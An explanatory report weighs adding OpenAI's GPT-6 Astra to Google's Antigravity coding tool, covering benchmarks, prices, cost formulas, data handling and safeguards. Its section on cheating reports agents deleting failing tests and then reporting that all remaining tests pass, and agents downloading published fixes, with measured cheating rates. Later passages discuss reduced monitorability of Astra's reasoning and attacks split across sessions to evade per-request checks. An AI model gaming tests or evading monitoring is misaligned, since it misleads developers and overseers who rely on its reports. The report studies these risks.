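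FrontierCS 2 deletes the key code from published computer science papers and asks agents to write a better version. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Argon beat Astra by four tasks out of 48, a small margin. Argon's score in the Vals AI test looks oddly low, because Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash got 81.3% under the same harness. A problem with the run may explain the score better than a lack of ability.

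Whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model scores higher also depends on the test. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE, a test of work in large codebases, but was 1.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Overall, Astra and the best Claude models seem close, and Gemini seems weaker on the work that FrontierCode measures. Astra could therefore be an improvement for an Antigravity user who relies on Gemini for difficult changes, but it would matter less to someone who already has Opus 5.5 there.

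### Why these scores don't carry over to Antigravity

Most of these leaderboards compare whole products, such as Astra in Codex against Opus in Claude Code. In Antigravity, both models would run in Google's harness, and one might lose more performance than the other, which can change their ranking. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the model scored only about 81 to 83% in the harness that Anthropic used for its own models. At that score, GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models shrank or disappeared.

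FrontierCode also mixes harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version ran models in Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. Epoch AI's chart shows each model at its best reasoning setting, and both Opus 5.5 and Astra ran at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a developer who leaves Antigravity on a lower reasoning setting shouldn't expect the same results.

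Benchmark agents also work under conditions they wouldn't have in an office. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows up to eight hours per task so that time limits rarely affect the score. The developer at the shop would probably stop an agent long before that, or give it a hint. Her hints could make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but benchmarks like this one don't include that kind of help.

### How often agents cheat

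A coding agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. In the voucher example, instead of repairing the receipt page, an agent could delete the old test that its first fix broke, then truthfully report that every remaining test passed.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with figures on how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
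|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This is a point in favor of adding OpenAI's models to Antigravity, but Gray Swan tested a newer model than GPT-6 Astra, the one in Google's preview. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation compared two OpenAI models in OpenAI's own setting, so it can't show how Astra would compare with Gemini or Claude in Antigravity.

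Cheating is also hard to count. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that breaks the rules or goes beyond what the task allows, and uses another model to find such actions in records of the agent's work. That model can miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as minimums. Testers who define cheating differently could get quite different rates for the same agent.

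The tool's settings can affect cheating too. When Liu and Han first ran their experiment with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access. A sandbox in Antigravity could block that kind of shortcut for any model. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a test, because the agent needs permission to edit the shop's code.

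### Using one model to review another's code

A tool that offers several companies' models could have one model check another's work. Models from different companies may make different mistakes. If Astra wrongly assumed that nothing else used the number it skipped, a second copy of Astra might do the same, while Gemini might spot the problem with the receipts.

GitHub has built a system that sometimes works this way. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes how it chooses between three approaches for each request:

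- One model does the whole task.
- A cheaper model tries first, and a stronger one takes over if the result isn't good enough.
- One model writes the code, a model from another family reviews it, and the first model revises it once. The reviewer can't run commands or change files.

HydraFusion scored 4.9 points higher than Claude Opus 5 alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1.5 points lower on DeepSWE and 0.1 points lower on a test GitHub made from real Copilot sessions. These results cover all three approaches together, so they can't show how much the reviews helped. The gain on Terminal-Bench might have come mainly from sending each task to a suitable model. GitHub also tuned the system on the same three benchmarks and published its best version's results, so the system probably looks better here than it would on new work.

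Snorkel AI lists Copilot Fusion first on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1 with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which both scored 65.8%. Its name suggests it's related to HydraFusion. The result is encouraging for combining models in general, but it has the same limitation as evidence about reviews.

A better test would have two models review the same set of code changes, some with known bugs. One reviewer would come from the same family as the model that wrote the code, and the other from a different family. The test would count the real bugs each reviewer found and the false alarms it raised, because a false alarm could lead the original model to change correct code. It's reasonable to expect some benefit from a second company's model, but without a test like this there's no good estimate of how large it is.

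Antigravity's users can already ask Claude to review Gemini's changes, or Gemini to review Claude's, without waiting for OpenAI's models. Developers who prefer Codex can open the same code in Claude Code for a review. Astra would give Antigravity a third family of models for reviewing code, so some developers would no longer have to switch tools.

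## What choosing between models costs developers and companies

At December 2026 list prices, GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much as Gemini 4 Argon for the same amount of new text. Offering both models is only useful if Astra's results sometimes justify the extra cost and switching between them costs little. Both conditions seem likely to hold for short coding jobs paid for by the token, because the tokens cost much less than the developer's time. Usage limits and company approvals are bigger obstacles than price.

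### List prices

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the service has already processed in an earlier round.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
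| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |

The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for Luna's, which is the rate OpenAI gives for Codex. The Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The table doesn't include other companies' models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Google Cloud lists on a separate page.

These prices change quickly. A promotion halved Argon's price until the end of November. When it ended, Astra went from five times Argon's price to two and a half times. Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price on 1 January.

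In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that customers had become much more interested in price and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure to lower prices. GPT-6.2 Astra also costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, the older model in Google's preview. Unless Google adds GPT-6.2 Astra, its customers could pay more for the older model than OpenAI charges for the newer one directly.

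Google and OpenAI had not published prices for the GPT models on Google Cloud when the preview began. Amazon's prices are probably the best guide. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's cloud at OpenAI's own price and again at 10% more. OpenAI and Google both charge 10% more for processing data in a chosen region, which may explain the higher listing.

### What Antigravity's plans include

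Individual subscribers pay a monthly fee and get a usage allowance. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained* (2026), a third-party guide, checked the plans against Google's documentation on 30 October:

| Plan | US price per month | Allowance | Main models after 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Refills weekly | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | Same as free | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
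| AI Pro | $19.99 | Refills every five hours, up to a weekly limit | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | 5 or 20 times Pro's | Same as Pro |

The last column applies only if Google removed Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss on 2 November, as planned. Free users would then have only Google's models to choose from, since Astra is being added for paying customers.

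Google doesn't publish the size of Pro's allowance, so a subscriber can't work out in advance how many bug fixes it would cover. Google says the limits depend on how much work the agent does, and a simple edit uses far less of the allowance than a long task across many files.

Pro and Ultra subscribers who use up their allowance can buy AI credits, which Antigravity deducts at the standard API price of whichever model they choose. If Google applied this rule to OpenAI's models, these subscribers would pay two and a half times as much for Astra's output as for Argon's. They can instead turn off automatic spending and wait for their allowance to refill.

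Google doesn't let individuals connect their own API accounts to Antigravity to get around the limits. Under the current rules, a developer therefore couldn't pay for Astra in Antigravity through an OpenAI account.

Google Cloud customers on the organization plan pay for usage at API prices, according to TrustRadius' *Google Antigravity Pricing Plan Options*. A company would therefore see the price difference between Astra and Argon on its bill. Individual subscribers would mostly notice it in how quickly their allowance ran out.

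### Do other companies' models have tighter limits?

In *Plans*, its documentation for Antigravity's original free preview, Google at first promised a "generous" limit for Gemini 3 Pro and a "more conservative" combined limit for the other companies' models.

Later evidence comes mostly from complaints. In February, Chungsan_Han (2026) reported in *Pro Plan (Feb Subscribed)* that Antigravity had locked Claude and gpt-oss for 91 hours on a Pro account, while Gemini was due to reset within five hours. Someone replied on Google's forum that Google had set weekly limits for all models. Those limits may still have differed in size, and this user clearly reached the one on other companies' models first.

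In May, Google responded to complaints by tripling the Gemini limits on paid plans, then tripled them again, according to Android Authority. Unless Google also raised the limits on Claude and gpt-oss, the gap between those limits and Gemini's widened.

Antigravity now shows separate allowances for Gemini and for "Claude and GPT" models. One Ultra subscriber, in the forum post *Tokenomics for Ultra*, had used 77% of the Gemini allowance and 60% of the other. Google doesn't say how large either allowance is, so outsiders can't tell which is more restrictive. The same subscriber complained of getting about four productive hours a day from Antigravity, but up to 18 from a separate Claude subscription. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it makes sense for a company to be more generous with its own model than with one it has to pay for.

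If Google puts OpenAI's frontier models in the existing "Claude and GPT" group, a subscriber who uses Astra heavily would have less of the group's allowance left for Claude. She would have another model to choose from, but her total allowance for non-Google models would not increase. Gemini has a separate allowance, so a developer who runs out of Claude can still use Gemini.

### The cost of a fix that the developer accepts

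If the online shop pays by the token, one attempt to fix the voucher bug costs the sum of its fresh input, cached input and output tokens, each multiplied by its price. Most of the input is cached because the agent resends the whole conversation every round.

In this example, one attempt uses 100,000 tokens of fresh input, 900,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output. These numbers are invented, but the share of input that is cached, 90%, is in the range Arjmandi measured.

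| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | $0.90 | $0.18 |
| Output | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| One attempt | $2.90 | $0.98 |

This estimate assumes both models use the same number of tokens, though one may well need more rounds than the other. It also leaves out OpenAI's charge for storing text in the cache, which could raise Astra's cost here by as much as 25 cents.

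The developer also has to review each attempt. Call the token cost of an attempt *c*, the cost of reviewing it *r*, and the probability that she accepts it *p*. Let *E* be the average total cost of getting a fix she accepts. She always pays *c* + *r* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* she rejects it and is back where she started, with an average of *E* still to spend:

*E* = *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*) × *E*

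Collecting the *E* terms gives *p* × *E* = *c* + *r*, so:

*E* = (*c* + *r*) / *p*

Now suppose a review takes ten minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so *r* is $10, and she accepts 80% of Astra's attempts and 60% of Argon's. (These acceptance rates are made up.) An accepted fix then costs $12.90 / 0.8 = $16.13 with Astra and $10.98 / 0.6 = $18.30 with Argon. Astra is cheaper overall, even though its tokens cost almost three times as much.

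If reviews were free, Argon would cost $1.63 and the other model $3.63. The two models cost the same overall when a review costs $4.78, or a little under five minutes of the developer's time.

In general, the more expensive model costs less overall if its success rate is higher by a larger proportion than its cost per attempt, including review. With a $10 review, an attempt costs $12.90 with Astra and $10.98 with Argon, which is 17.5% more, so Astra's success rate has to be more than 17.5% higher. If Argon succeeds 60% of the time, Astra needs to succeed more than 70.5% of the time. If Argon succeeded 70% of the time, Astra's 80% success rate wouldn't be high enough.

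If Astra's success rate were 5 points lower in Antigravity, at 75%, an accepted fix would cost $17.20, still less than with Argon. GPT-6.1 Sol might cost less than either. With the same token counts, it would cost 49 cents per attempt, so an accepted fix would cost less than with Astra if the developer accepted more than about 65% of Sol's fixes.

### When the first attempt fails

The formula assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened in the first. That's often false, because a model that gets the receipt page wrong once may well do so again. The formula then underestimates the cost of retrying.

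Liu and Han's reruns suggest that after a bad fix, it's probably better to try a different model than to run the same one again. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success on every task, running it twice would give different results on about 32% of tasks. On the hard tasks they reran, the typical figure was only 13%, while switching to another model changed 26% of results. Some of those changes were for the worse, but a developer would only switch after a failure, when she has little to lose.

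This is a good argument for having several models in one tool. It doesn't follow that she should start with the cheapest. Under the assumptions above, trying Argon once and then using Astra for the failures would cost $17.43 on average, more than starting with Astra, because she has to review Argon's failed fixes too. If automatic tests caught most bad fixes and a review cost only $1, trying Argon first would cost $3.93, compared with $4.88 for using Astra from the start. (Both calculations assume that Astra still succeeds 80% of the time on bugs that Argon failed to fix.)

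### Switching in the middle of a task

A cache stores one model's processing of a text, so a different model can't use it. Suppose the conversation about the voucher bug has reached 80,000 tokens with Argon. Rereading it from Argon's cache costs 1.6 cents. If the developer switches to Astra, the new model has to process all 80,000 tokens as fresh input, which costs 80 cents. After that, rereading them from Astra's cache costs 8 cents a round.

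In this example, losing the cache therefore costs about 72 cents compared with using Astra from the start. Few developers would stay with a model that was stuck just to save 72 cents.

Switching models costs more in long sessions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prices for input and cached text double when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. In a 500,000-token conversation, the first call after switching to Astra would cost $10 for input alone, and rereading the conversation would then cost $1 a round. OpenAI sells cache storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours, so a developer who switches away from Astra and returns after a long break may have to pay the uncached input price again.

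She could avoid most of this by starting a new conversation with a short summary of what the first model found. A 10,000-token summary would cost 10 cents to read with Astra. But if the summary left out something important, she could easily lose more in time than she saved on tokens.

### Budgets and spending controls

A company may choose a model for reasons other than the cost of each fix. If it buys OpenAI's models through Google Cloud, it can use its committed spend and pay one bill. It also wouldn't necessarily lose a Flexible Savings Plans discount by moving some work from Gemini to Astra.

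But letting developers choose between models can make budgets harder to predict. Suppose the shop grows to 20 developers who each run ten attempts a day, 20 days a month. At the costs above, those 4,000 attempts would cost $3,920 with Argon and $11,600 with Astra, so the monthly bill could nearly triple depending on which model the developers choose.

In August 2026, Google introduced new billing options and cost controls for agents, including those in Antigravity and Android Studio, according to Morange. These could prevent an unexpectedly high bill at the end of the month, but a manager who looked only at token costs might set the limit too low. In the worked example, Astra costs more in tokens but saves a larger amount in review time, which appears in a different budget.

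### Access, logs and customer data

According to Digital Matters, Google says the OpenAI models run behind isolated gateways with unified audit logs. Customers can also use VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that restricts how data leaves a company's cloud services. AWS also offers tools to govern access to Astra and audit calls to it. The advantage for a Google Cloud customer is that its security team has probably set up Google's versions already.

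The controls may not cover everything a coding agent does. A log of model calls could record when a developer used Astra, but not necessarily every command Antigravity then ran on her laptop. A company that needs both records would need to check whether Antigravity logs those commands.

Google promises not to train foundation models on customers' prompts, context and outputs, and says this data will stay within designated boundaries. For the shop, the data would include the checkout code the agent sends to Astra and the fix Astra returns. Google made these promises about the OpenAI service on Google Cloud, so a company should confirm that they also apply when its developers use that service through Antigravity.

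So far, Google has made these promises to businesses, and they may not cover individual subscribers. During Antigravity's free preview, Google said that individual accounts came under terms based on its general terms of service, not Google Cloud's enterprise terms. Those documents are old, and Google could write new terms for OpenAI's models.

Pogorelec reported that, as of October, Google planned to add two stronger protections, zero data retention and Confidential Compute. Google gave no date for either. With zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Confidential Compute protects data while a computer is processing it.

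OpenAI already offers zero data retention to eligible customers who use its API directly. A company that requires it may therefore be better off buying from OpenAI until Google offers it too, even if that means a separate bill and another security review.

### Whose safeguards apply?

OpenAI's rules on misuse matter more with Astra than with its earlier models. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit well-protected systems without a person guiding each step if it has the right access and tools, and a coding agent gives it some of those tools.

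Google and OpenAI don't appear to have said publicly whose usage policy applies when an OpenAI model runs through Google, or which company watches for misuse. Customers will most likely have to follow both companies' rules. Gemini Enterprise administrators already have to accept the provider's terms before they turn on Claude, and OpenAI stopped supplying Cursor because it didn't trust Cursor's new owner to follow OpenAI's terms. This is an inference from similar cases, so a company should ask for the answer in its contract.

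It's also unclear how much of OpenAI's protection would carry over. Astra's training to refuse harmful requests should still apply wherever it runs. But OpenAI also does extra monitoring of sessions in which Astra uses tools, which requires access to those sessions. If Google operates the service and keeps all the data inside the customer's boundary, OpenAI may not be able to do this monitoring itself. Google would then have to run equivalent checks, or the two companies would need a way to share warnings.

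Checking each request separately may miss attacks spread across sessions. An attacker could ask for a list of a website's weak points in one session and a working exploit in another, without either request looking serious alone. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. It previews Private Safety Processing, a system intended to strengthen safeguards across interactions while remaining compatible with zero data retention. Neither OpenAI nor Google has said whether Google will use it.

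Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Horne notes that one of its reasoning techniques can make its chain of thought harder for researchers to follow, and that OpenAI's own safety report found that people can monitor it less well. A company that relies on reading the model's reasoning to catch misuse would therefore see less, whichever cloud it uses.

Cloud providers can also limit who gets Astra. Microsoft first released it through a limited access program, and Google's preview is invitation-only. That helps for now, but the safeguard will end when the models go on general sale unless Google keeps some restrictions on Astra.

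Most developers fixing voucher bugs will never notice Astra's safeguards, but a safeguard could block a legitimate test if they ask Astra to attack the shop's own checkout page to look for weaknesses. OpenAI sells a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, through a trusted-access program, and Google has "Cyber Permissive" versions of some Gemini models. Google hasn't announced plans to sell GPT-6 Cyber, so a security team may still need a direct account with OpenAI.
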